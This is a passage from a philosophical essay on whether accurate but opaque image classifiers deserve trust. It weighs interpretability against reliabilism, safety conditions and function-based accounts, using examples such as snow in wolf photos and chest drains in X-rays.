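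Researchers could check one such pattern in bowel cancer. In *Interpretable survival prediction for colorectal cancer using deep learning*, Wulczyn, Steiner and colleagues (2021) trained a network to predict survival from microscope slides of 3,652 cases. Its risk scores added information beyond nine standard clinical measures. Known features such as tumour stage and grade explained only 18% of the variation in the scores, so the network was using something else.

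To find out what, the researchers grouped small patches of the slides by how similar they looked. The amount of each group on a slide explained 73% to 80% of the variation. The group most strongly linked to high risk showed clusters of abnormal tumour cells next to fat, which pathologists did not routinely record.

The researchers then tested the pattern without relying on the network's risk score. It predicted survival by itself, and people could learn to recognise it with at least 87% accuracy. In a later study, pathologists scored the pattern by eye in patients from another hospital, and it was again associated with shorter survival. A pattern produced by the scanner would probably have failed these checks. The checks don't show that the cells next to fat cause the worse outcome, since the pattern may partly reflect how far the tumour has spread into the surrounding tissue.

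### From the model to the world

Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, argue that skipping such checks would be a mistake, no matter how accurate the model is or how well an explanation describes it. Reliability is how well the model's answers match what happens in the world, and faithfulness is how well the explanation matches the model. Neither measures whether the model works the way the world does, so the two together can't show that the world is organised as the explanation describes.

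In DeGrave's study of COVID-19 detectors, the heat maps highlighted side markers in the same way as lungs, so the maps alone didn't show which was spurious and which was genuine. Researchers could tell them apart because they knew how the images had been collected and what radiologists look for.

Suppose sick patients lie differently from healthy ones during an X-ray at every hospital where anyone can test. A network that relies on posture and one that relies on signs of the disease would then give the same answers for every available patient, so testing at more hospitals of the same kind wouldn't distinguish them. An X-ray of a sick patient in a healthy person's posture would, but someone has to arrange that case or edit an image to create it. Doing so requires knowing which parts of the image belong to the disease.

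In the last case, the model is right about every possible input and uses no misleading feature, but it may still work differently from the thing it predicts. For example, one program finds the sum of the numbers from 1 to n by adding them one by one, and another calculates n(n + 1)/2. Both are always right, but faithful explanations of them would describe different procedures. Explaining one of these programs therefore would not show how a sealed adding machine finds the same sum.

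A developer could respond by building known causes into the model, so that it can only work in the right way. Oh and Jin reply that the knowledge then comes from the developer's assumptions rather than the model's success. They also accept that explanations can suggest hypotheses, if someone checks them against other evidence, as researchers did with the tumour cells next to fat.

The argument is strongest against scientists who want to learn about nature from a model. It is weaker against a user who only wants correct labels, and Oh and Jin agree that reliable tracking can justify belief in a prediction. A faithful explanation would also be useful in the posture case, because it would show that one network relies on posture and the other on disease, even though their test results were the same. But it would not show the user that posture is the wrong thing to rely on.

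### Knowledge from outside the model

Judging whether a process is appropriate therefore takes knowledge of the task that neither the model nor its explanation provides. Sometimes everyone has that knowledge, as when a classifier uses snow to identify wolves. A person can object to a classifier's use of a chest drain only if they know that doctors insert the drain after the diagnosis. Nobody yet knows enough to say whether brown spots near a mole are relevant evidence.

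This makes intrinsic trust harder to obtain where a model might be most valuable. Jacovi and colleagues require the model's process to match what the user already considers sound reasoning. A pathologist who applied that requirement to the bowel cancer network at the start might have rejected a useful pattern because it was new to her. She would have been right to withhold trust until someone had checked the pattern, but its being new to her did not mean that the network relied on a shortcut.

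It helps to record what each judgement depends on. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026), a paper on judging the quality of texts, argues that when quality can't be observed, no statistic from a single collection of observations can decide whether a feature is spurious. For each suspected feature, it lists the tests run, the results, and the assumption behind each test. A hospital could do the same for the drain, and a doctor who rejected one of the assumptions would know which conclusion to reconsider.

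The people who make these judgements may also want different things. Bell and Wang cite a proposal that developers, users and others with differing interests should each define tests for a model. An emergency department and a research archive could agree fully on how an X-ray network uses the drain and still reasonably disagree about whether to use the network.

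## Is a good record enough for trust?

Many users don't know enough to judge whether a classifier uses relevant evidence. Counting its correct answers is much easier. If a classifier has labelled thousands of pictures correctly, a user may reasonably ask why she should care how it did so. Several philosophers and computer scientists think she need not, at least when deciding whether to believe its answers. In the terms of Jacovi and colleagues, they think extrinsic trust is enough. Others reply that a classifier can be right nearly all the time without giving its users knowledge, because it may be right partly by luck.

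### Reliabilism

Reliabilism, as the philosopher Alvin Goldman proposed it in 1979, holds that a belief is justified if it comes from a reliable process, meaning one that yields a high share of true beliefs. The believer doesn't need to know how the process works. Someone who looks out of the window and sees rain is justified in believing that it is raining, even if she knows nothing about how vision works.

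A reliable process may sometimes fail, and a single success does not make a process reliable. *Grounds for trust* (Durán and Formanek, 2018) quotes Goldman's comparison with an espresso machine. If a reliable machine made today's good cup, tomorrow's will probably be good too, but there is much less reason to expect that if an unreliable machine made today's cup by luck.

Durán and Formanek apply the theory to computer simulations, such as models of an epidemic. A simulation involves too many steps for anyone to check, so if justified belief required checking every step, nobody could be justified in believing a simulation's results. They propose that researchers are justified in believing the results if the simulation is reliable, a view they call computational reliabilism. They expect much of it to apply to other uses of computers. A neural network with millions of weights also involves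 too many steps for anyone to check.

Durán and Formanek describe four sources of evidence that a simulation is reliable. The first is verification and validation, in which researchers check that the program solves its equations correctly and compare its results with measurements. The second is robustness analysis, which compares several models of the same thing. The third is the history of successes and failures, and the fourth is expert knowledge, which they consider weak by itself because experts' judgements can be idiosyncratic.

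Robustness analysis, which checks whether different models agree, is harder to apply to classifiers than to simulations. In Durán and Formanek's example, researchers compared two simulations of an epidemic, one that represented individual Italians and their contacts and another based on movements between areas. Agreement between the simulations is informative because they rest on different assumptions. But ten networks trained on the same photographs of wolves might agree only because they all rely on the snow in the pictures.

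Goldman's theory requires only that the process be reliable, not that anyone show that it is. Durán and Formanek also require a researcher who relies on a checking method to be able to give reasons for thinking that the method works. Those reasons will depend on further methods, and Durán and Formanek admit that they cannot say where the chain ends.

A later version for AI appears in Durán and Pozzi (2025), in *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI*. It groups the evidence into three indicators of reliability:

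| Indicator | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Technical performance | Accuracy and error rates, but also how people designed the system and collected its data |
| Scientific practice | How the system makes use of established theories and findings |
| Scrutiny by a community | Debate, replication and independent testing before people accept the results |

One example of scrutiny involves a program from the company BenevolentAI that identified the drug baricitinib as a possible treatment for COVID-19. Other researchers warned that the drug might increase herpes infections in some patients, and the team behind the program agreed to be cautious about recommending it for those patients.

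These indicators cover much more than a high score. For example, a reviewer who asked how researchers collected the X-rays for the early COVID-19 detectors would have learned that the positive and negative images came from different places, and could have suspected a shortcut without looking inside any network.

Durán and Pozzi acknowledge two weaknesses. A medical system may count as reliable even if it tells one patient with cancer that she is healthy, and users may reasonably want to reconsider the system after such a mistake. Users also rarely have every relevant indicator, so they may give too much weight to the few they have. A developer who knows only the accuracy on a random split has this second problem.

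### Drugs, pacemakers and black boxes

Medicine has long relied on treatments that nobody fully understands, as the philosopher Alex John London points out in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019). Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before researchers discovered how it relieves pain, and researchers are still unsure how lithium steadies mood. Doctors had good reason to use both drugs because patients got better. London concludes that it can be a mistake to prefer a less accurate AI system because it is easier to explain.

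However, a drug trial controls for more than an ordinary test of a classifier does. Researchers assign patients to the drug or the placebo at random, so the two groups should not differ systematically in age or diet. But when developers split photographs at random, wolves still appear on snow in both halves. A closer equivalent of a drug trial would assign backgrounds to animals at random, as the background-swapping experiments did.

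Maya Krishnan's *Against Interpretability* (2020) argues that people usually want an interpretable system as a means to something else, such as justified beliefs or protection from discrimination, and that they can often achieve this in other ways. For example, a hospital can find out whether a classifier works less well on dark skin by comparing its errors on patients with dark and light skin, without an account of the network's layers.

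Shen (2022) makes the strongest claim for testing in *Trust in AI*, arguing that being able to run the model at will is both necessary and sufficient for trust, and that interpretability is neither. Like Jacovi and colleagues, Shen starts from a contract that states what the model is supposed to do, but adds that the contract should also specify the data on which the model has to do it. A person judges how likely the model is to fulfil the contract by using "behaviour certificates", which pair evidence with conclusions about the model's behaviour. For example, if a classifier labels a picture correctly when it is upright but mislabels it when it is rotated, the classifier will probably mislabel other rotated pictures.

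Shen then distinguishes four levels of access:

| Level | The person's access to the model |
|---|---|
| 0 | Doesn't know that it exists |
| 1 | Knows about it but can run it only to a limited extent |
| 2 | Can run it at will but can't see inside |
| 3 | Can run it at will and understand its workings |

In Shen's view, trust in a model depends only on what the model will do. A person at level 2 can run the model on any data and collect all the evidence she needs about its behaviour, so she doesn't need level 3. Heart patients come to trust a pacemaker in much the same way. They check their pulse at first, then gradually stop as the device keeps working.

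People who understand a model but can't run it may also lack enough evidence to trust it. Engineers can trust a very short program after reading it, but they test longer ones, and some questions about some programs can only be answered by running them. Regulators likewise require trials of a drug even if the theory behind it is convincing.

Shen qualifies both claims. Understanding a model's internals can be enough for simple models and contracts, and thorough testing can take enormous effort. Interpretability can also reduce the data needed and help when people have not stated the contract precisely. One of Shen's behaviour certificates is the discovery that a network uses spoons to recognise chocolate sauce. This is evidence about the network's process, and Shen counts it because it predicts mistakes on pictures of spoons without sauce.

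A tester who can run any picture through a classifier may still not run the right ones. Even if each pixel could only be black or white, a picture of 10 by 10 pixels would have more than 10³⁰ possible versions. She therefore has to choose which pictures to test, and her choice depends on what she thinks might mislead the classifier. Anyone with access to the wolf classifier could have tested it on a wolf on grass, but they would have had no particular reason to unless they suspected that the background mattered.

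### Does trust require an explanation?

The answer may depend on what "trust" means. Baron (2025) argues in *Trust, Explainability and AI* that the kinds of trust appropriate for AI don't require an explanation, while accepting that other kinds plausibly do.

In the ABC interview *AI, reliability and trust* (2025), Baron says that relying on a diagnostic system depends on its accuracy across a wide variety of cases, which people can measure from its answers alone. He imagines finding an alien device in a field that suggests recipes. If the recipes suited the finder's tastes for long enough, it would be reasonable to rely on the device even if nobody could ever explain how it works. He thinks explanations make reliance easier but are not strictly necessary.

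In *AI, Trust and Reliability*, Robertson (2025) defends this position against the philosopher Ning Fan, who argues that opaque systems are not appropriate objects of trust. Robertson relies on Baron's condition that users must have a sound inductive basis, meaning that past cases give them good reason to expect similar results in future.

The alien device meets that condition unusually well. Its owner tastes every meal, so she notices mistakes at once, and a bad dinner does little harm. A doctor may not learn for years that a classifier missed a melanoma. The owner also has no reason to think her tastes will change suddenly, whereas a hospital may buy a new camera next month. A sound inductive basis is therefore harder to get for many classifiers than for the device, although this doesn't refute Baron.

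### The stopped clock and the Blue Bus

In *Machine Learning and Knowledge*, Vandenburgh (2023) accepts that beliefs based on an accurate classifier may be justified, but argues that trust requires knowledge. He begins with a COVID-19 detector like those in DeGrave's study, which relies partly on the space above the patient's shoulders, and supposes that it is still accurate in use.

His argument builds on a familiar example of a true and justified belief that isn't knowledge. Someone looks at a clock that reads 8:14 and believes it is 8:14. She is right, and clocks are usually reliable. But this clock has stopped, and she happened to look at one of the two moments a day when it is right. Most philosophers would say she doesn't know the time, because her belief is true by luck.

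Reading a clock is a good method, even if one has the bad luck to read a particular clock that is wrong. The COVID-19 detector's method itself relies on luck, because its answer depends on how the patient was positioned. Vandenburgh therefore uses a second example, in which a bus has caused a crash and the only evidence is that the Blue Bus company runs 80% of the buses in the city. Anyone who blames Blue Bus in such cases will be right much more often than wrong, but she doesn't know that Blue Bus caused this crash, because the statistic has no direct connection to the bus involved.

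A classifier can be accurate without using relevant evidence. If a disease is rare, a program that always answers "healthy" is nearly always right, but its answer doesn't depend on the patient's X-ray.

For Vandenburgh, trusting a classifier means treating its answer as enough for belief, without looking for more evidence. In the bus case, people would want to hear from witnesses before they closed the inquiry or punished the company. A common explanation is that people should stop inquiring, or act on a claim, only once they know it is true. If so, a classifier deserves trust only if its users are in a position to know its answers are correct.

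The bus case may be persuasive partly because it concerns punishment. If a passenger had left an umbrella on a bus and couldn't remember the company, she could sensibly call Blue Bus first without knowing that the umbrella was there. Doctors likewise often start treatment before they know the diagnosis, because waiting would be more dangerous. Vandenburgh's argument is compatible with this, since it concerns complete reliance on a classifier and he accepts that people may also use its answer as one piece of evidence among several. Many uses of classifiers are of that second kind, and his argument doesn't show that they require knowledge.

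*Living with Uncertainty* (Peters 2024) argues that trust in science that uses AI does not require full transparency. Some uncertainty is inevitable even in science done entirely by people, because any inference from observed cases to others may be wrong. This would defeat a demand for certainty, but Vandenburgh does not make that demand. On Vandenburgh's view, a belief that could conceivably have been false can still be knowledge, provided that it could not easily have been false.

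### Could the answer easily have been false?

Philosophers call this the safety condition. A belief is safe if it is true in every possible situation similar to the actual one in which the person still holds it. The belief based on the stopped clock is unsafe, because the person could easily have looked a minute later, when the clock would still have read 8:14. Likewise, a classifier's answer is safe if it is correct in every similar situation in which the classifier gives that answer.

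A situation w′ is near the actual situation w if d(w, w′) < ε, where d measures distance and ε is a small number. Vandenburgh gives two reasons not to measure this distance by comparing pictures pixel by pixel. If a patient stood a few centimetres to the left, the situation would hardly differ, yet most of the pixels in the X-ray might change. If a hacker replaced a healthy patient's X-ray with an exact copy of a sick patient's, the two patients' images would be identical, although their situations would be very far apart. Someone therefore has to judge which situations are near, much as someone has to judge which features are relevant.

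A researcher can test whether a correct answer was safe by editing the image. If the answer was "COVID-19", the researcher can keep the background and replace the diseased lungs with healthy ones. If the classifier still answers "COVID-19", and such an image could easily have come from a healthy patient, the original answer was unsafe.

Keeping attackers away from a classifier's inputs can be enough to meet this condition, even if the classifier would fail under attack. An opponent who knows enough about a network can often fool it by changing a few pixels, but people can be fooled too. Visitors to an ordinary zoo know that they are looking at zebras, even though someone could paint a mule to look like one. Vandenburgh argues that such tricks undermine knowledge only where they are likely.

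### An irrelevant feature that does no harm

A classifier can also use an irrelevant feature and still give safe answers. Vandenburgh imagines a model that has to report whether x is 0 or 1. It also receives y, which is 0 or 1 and has nothing to do with x. The model calculates:

z = x + 0.3xy

It answers 1 if z is greater than 0.5, and 0 otherwise. There are only four possible inputs:

| x | y | z | Answer | Correct? |
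|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| 1 | 1 | 1.3 | 1 | Yes |

When x is 1, y raises the score by 0.3, so a faithful explanation of the last row would list y as an influence. But the score is above 0.5 with or without y, and the answer is always correct. In the terms of Veitch and colleagues, changing y changes the score but never the answer. A user who rejected this model for using an irrelevant feature would be rejecting a model that is always correct. Vandenburgh concludes that such an explanation can be evidence of a problem, but that further evidence may show there is none.

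The example depends on the model receiving x exactly. Suppose instead that x is a network's estimate, between 0 and 1, of how much the animal in a picture looks like a wolf, and y is 1 if there is snow. A clear picture of a wolf might have x = 0.95, so snow wouldn't change the answer. A husky in fog might have x = 0.45. On grass, its score is 0.45 and the model correctly answers "husky". On snow, the score is 0.45 + 0.135 = 0.585, so the model answers "wolf". Snow changes the answer whenever x is between about 0.385 and 0.5.

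Whether the irrelevant feature matters therefore depends on how many pictures fall in that range. A user can't find this out by asking only whether the classifier uses snow, or by testing it only on clear pictures.

### Does a shortcut matter only because it causes mistakes?

A reliabilist can answer Vandenburgh that a shortcut is bad if it makes the classifier wrong more often in use, and otherwise doesn't matter. In the z example, y is harmless because it causes no mistakes, which seems to support this view.

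Another of Vandenburgh's cases, with invented numbers, shows where the two views differ. A detector answers "COVID-19" for every patient who has either COVID-19 or SARS, a related disease. At one hospital, 999 of the 1,000 patients it flags have COVID-19 and one has SARS. At another, 800 have COVID-19 and 200 have SARS. Vandenburgh holds that the detector can't give knowledge at the second hospital, even about the 800 patients it diagnoses correctly, because each could easily have been a SARS patient.

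A reliabilist who measures accuracy at the second hospital finds that a fifth of the positive answers are wrong, and also advises against relying on them. The two still disagree about whether to call the 800 correct beliefs justified or known.

The snow classifier would have a perfect record at a research station where the wolves always live outside on snow and the huskies always stay indoors. Vandenburgh could object that someone might let a husky out. If that could easily happen, it will probably happen sooner or later, and a reliabilist who counts likely future cases will expect mistakes too. Otherwise, it isn't a nearby possibility, and the classifier's answers are safe.

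Vandenburgh's account is somewhat unclear about which situations count as nearby. In the SARS case, he suggests that a situation is nearby if it is probable enough. Safety is then close to reliability measured for one kind of case at a time. But he also writes that safety can depend on pictures users may never meet, such as a warbler in front of water, a background the classifier associates with gulls. On this second reading, a classifier could fail the safety condition because of mistakes that are very unlikely to affect anyone, and it is less clear why a user should mind.

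So the reliabilist's answer is a fairly good account of what matters to someone who wants correct labels. But it doesn't follow that a good record is enough, because even an excellent record can be poor evidence of reliability. The station's record is perfect, but it contains no huskies on snow, so it can't show how the classifier would label one. Someone who knew that the classifier relied on snow could predict that it would mislabel a husky on snow.

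### Reliable over which pictures?

Reliability is a success rate over some range of cases, and the theory does not by itself determine the range. Philosophers call this the generality problem. When a person recognises a friend across a street at dusk, from 50 metres away, we can correctly describe how she formed her belief as using her eyesight, her eyesight at dusk, or her eyesight at dusk from 50 metres. These may have very different success rates.

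The same problem arises for the cow and camel classifier that relies on the background. A photograph of a cow on grass in a zoo is both a zoo picture and a picture with a typical background. The classifier gets 50% of zoo pictures right and 100% of pictures with typical backgrounds, so whether the belief that this is a cow comes from a reliable process depends on which description is the relevant one.

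Shen's contracts offer a practical solution by requiring people to state the data on which the model has to work. A zoo would choose zoo pictures and reject the classifier. This works well if the user can collect test pictures like the ones she will use it on. But she may not know how her pictures will differ from the test pictures, and an overall score for her zoo could still hide a group of pictures on which the classifier always fails.

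Evidence about how the classifier works helps because it shows a user how to divide up the cases. A user who knows that the classifier follows the background can sort the zoo's pictures by background and see that the classifier is right every time in one group and never in the other. If the user sorted them by day of the week instead, the classifier would probably be right about half the time on every day.

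The size of each group matters too. Suppose a classifier makes no mistakes on 3,000 pictures of one kind. If its true error rate were 0.1%, this would happen about one time in 20, so a much higher rate is unlikely. But if a rare group contains only 25 pictures, a classifier with a true error rate of 11% would also get them all right about one time in 20. A perfect record on the rare group therefore doesn't rule out an error rate that most hospitals would find unacceptable.

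### What if every likely change has been tested?

Suppose testers list every way the pictures might plausibly change, collect enough examples of each combination, and find that the classifier does well on all of them. An explanation would then add very little for a user who only wants correct labels. If it showed that the classifier uses an irrelevant feature, that feature would be as harmless as y in Vandenburgh's example, at least for the cases on the list.

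Such a list soon becomes too long to work through. Ten features that can each be present or absent give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, and testing 50 pictures of each takes 51,200 pictures. Some combinations may be so rare that nobody has 50. If good evidence shows that only two of the ten features affect the answer, testing the four remaining combinations takes 200 pictures. Interpretability can therefore reduce the amount of test data needed, as Shen accepts.

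The shorter test depends on the evidence being right. If a third feature also affects the answer, the test could miss it. Durán and Pozzi worry more generally that a program used to explain a classifier may itself be faulty or biased, and so may any program used to check it. They conclude that anyone who relies on such explanations must either keep checking until they reach a program that people can inspect themselves or simply accept one explanation as reliable.

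This is a good reason not to believe a heat map merely because a program produced it. It is less of a problem for simple experiments on the classifier. If someone covers the snow and the answer changes, they have evidence about how the classifier reaches its answer without needing a second program to interpret it. Computational reliabilism also relies on a chain of justification, since every method for establishing reliability needs support from other methods.

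Evidence about how a classifier works is also relevant to changes that nobody thought to test. If a hospital knows that its classifier responds to chest drains, it has a reason to test it again when a new supplier provides a different type of drain. A perfect score on the original tests would not have given the hospital that reason.

The same knowledge can help with individual patients. A doctor who knows that the classifier responds to drains can give less weight to a negative answer when the patient has no drain. This doesn't make the classifier more accurate, but it may make the doctor and classifier more accurate together. A reliabilist can accept this benefit by measuring the reliability of the pair. That measurement would be needed, because the experiments with clinicians and heat maps suggest that doctors can't be counted on to get the benefit.

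### Obligations that come from a function

Some philosophers think that even perfect reliability would not make something trustworthy. People rely on a lamp to light up, but they don't feel betrayed when it fails, as they might when a friend breaks a promise. Durán and Pozzi describe trust as reliance plus an "extra factor", and philosophers disagree about what that factor is. If it is goodwill, nobody can properly trust a classifier, because classifiers have no goodwill.

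Simion and Kelp (2023), in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence*, propose an account of trustworthiness that doesn't require the trusted thing to have a mind. On their view, something is trustworthy if it has a strong enough disposition to meet its obligations, and a machine's obligations come from its functions. A knife's function is to cut, both because its designer intended it to cut and because earlier knives benefited people by cutting well, so knives continued to exist.

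The second source matters when the design is bad. Suppose that a program for diagnosing cancer can't recognise the most ordinary tumours because of how it was designed. It works as designed, but people keep making programs of this kind because such programs recognise tumours, so this one fails to do what it is supposed to. Simion and Kelp hold that the function based on past success overrides the one based on design, and that the program is therefore untrustworthy.

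On this account, whether a system has to be explainable depends on its function. A credit-scoring program should provide reasons, because people who are refused a mortgage need to know why in order to improve their score. Simion and Kelp think that many diagnostic programs don't have to give patients reasons, because a layperson would understand little of them. They don't discuss what explanation a program should give the doctor who uses it, though a doctor could understand more.

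One objection is that a system can fulfil its function and still be untrustworthy. A video site may keep its recommendation program because it keeps people watching. If the program does this by recommending conspiracy theories, it fully meets the obligation that comes from its function, yet few people would call it trustworthy. Simion and Kelp could count only functions that involve representing the world correctly, but then it is unclear how their account would cover a program that writes useful code.

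The objection has less force against image classifiers, because their function is to identify correctly what a picture shows. The account still leaves open whether using a shortcut breaches the obligation to perform that function. Simion and Kelp describe proper functioning as working in a way that reliably succeeds in normal conditions. Whether the snow classifier does this depends on whether wolves normally appear only against snow. Someone has to decide which conditions are normal before applying the account, and that is the generality problem again.

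### Objecting to the grounds of a decision

People judged by a classifier may object to its reasons even if its answers are correct. Durán and Pozzi discuss a network that sorted identity photographs into "criminal" and "non-criminal" by features such as the curve of the mouth, with a reported accuracy of about 95%. They call it reliable but say that no one should trust its outputs. A judge who sent someone to prison because of the shape of their nose would violate that person's rights.

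One of the example's two objections is that the network may be much less accurate than the figure suggests. It could score 95% on one collection of photographs by using a shortcut created by how the researchers gathered them. Even if it were 95% accurate for both criminals and non-criminals, most of the people it flagged would not be criminals in a population where criminals are rare. Among 10,000 people of whom 100 are criminals, it would correctly flag 95 and wrongly flag 495.

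The other objection would hold even if the network never made a mistake. Vandenburgh writes that people can reasonably object to decisions about them that rest on the wrong features. A defendant can answer evidence about what he did by calling a witness or producing a receipt, but he has no similar way to answer an inference from how his mouth looks. A fair trial lets a defendant answer the evidence against him even if he is guilty.

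Accuracy still matters morally. Suppose a program using an irrelevant feature wrongly refuses help to 10 of 1,000 applicants, while one using only relevant features wrongly refuses 30. Someone who insists on the second program has to justify the 20 extra refusals to the people affected. The case for insisting on relevant features is stronger in a criminal court, where people are entitled to answer the evidence against them, than in a hospital, where most patients mainly want the correct diagnosis.

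A reliabilist can accept all of this, because reliabilism is a theory of what people are justified in believing, not of how they may treat each other. Baron's account of trust also allows for moral complaints, but against people rather than systems. A user who gives a system authority to decide expects it to work as its makers said it would. If it doesn't because they released it before it was safe, they have wronged her. Recognising a wolf by the snow around it doesn't wrong the wolf, so for animals the case against the shortcut depends on the mistakes it may cause.
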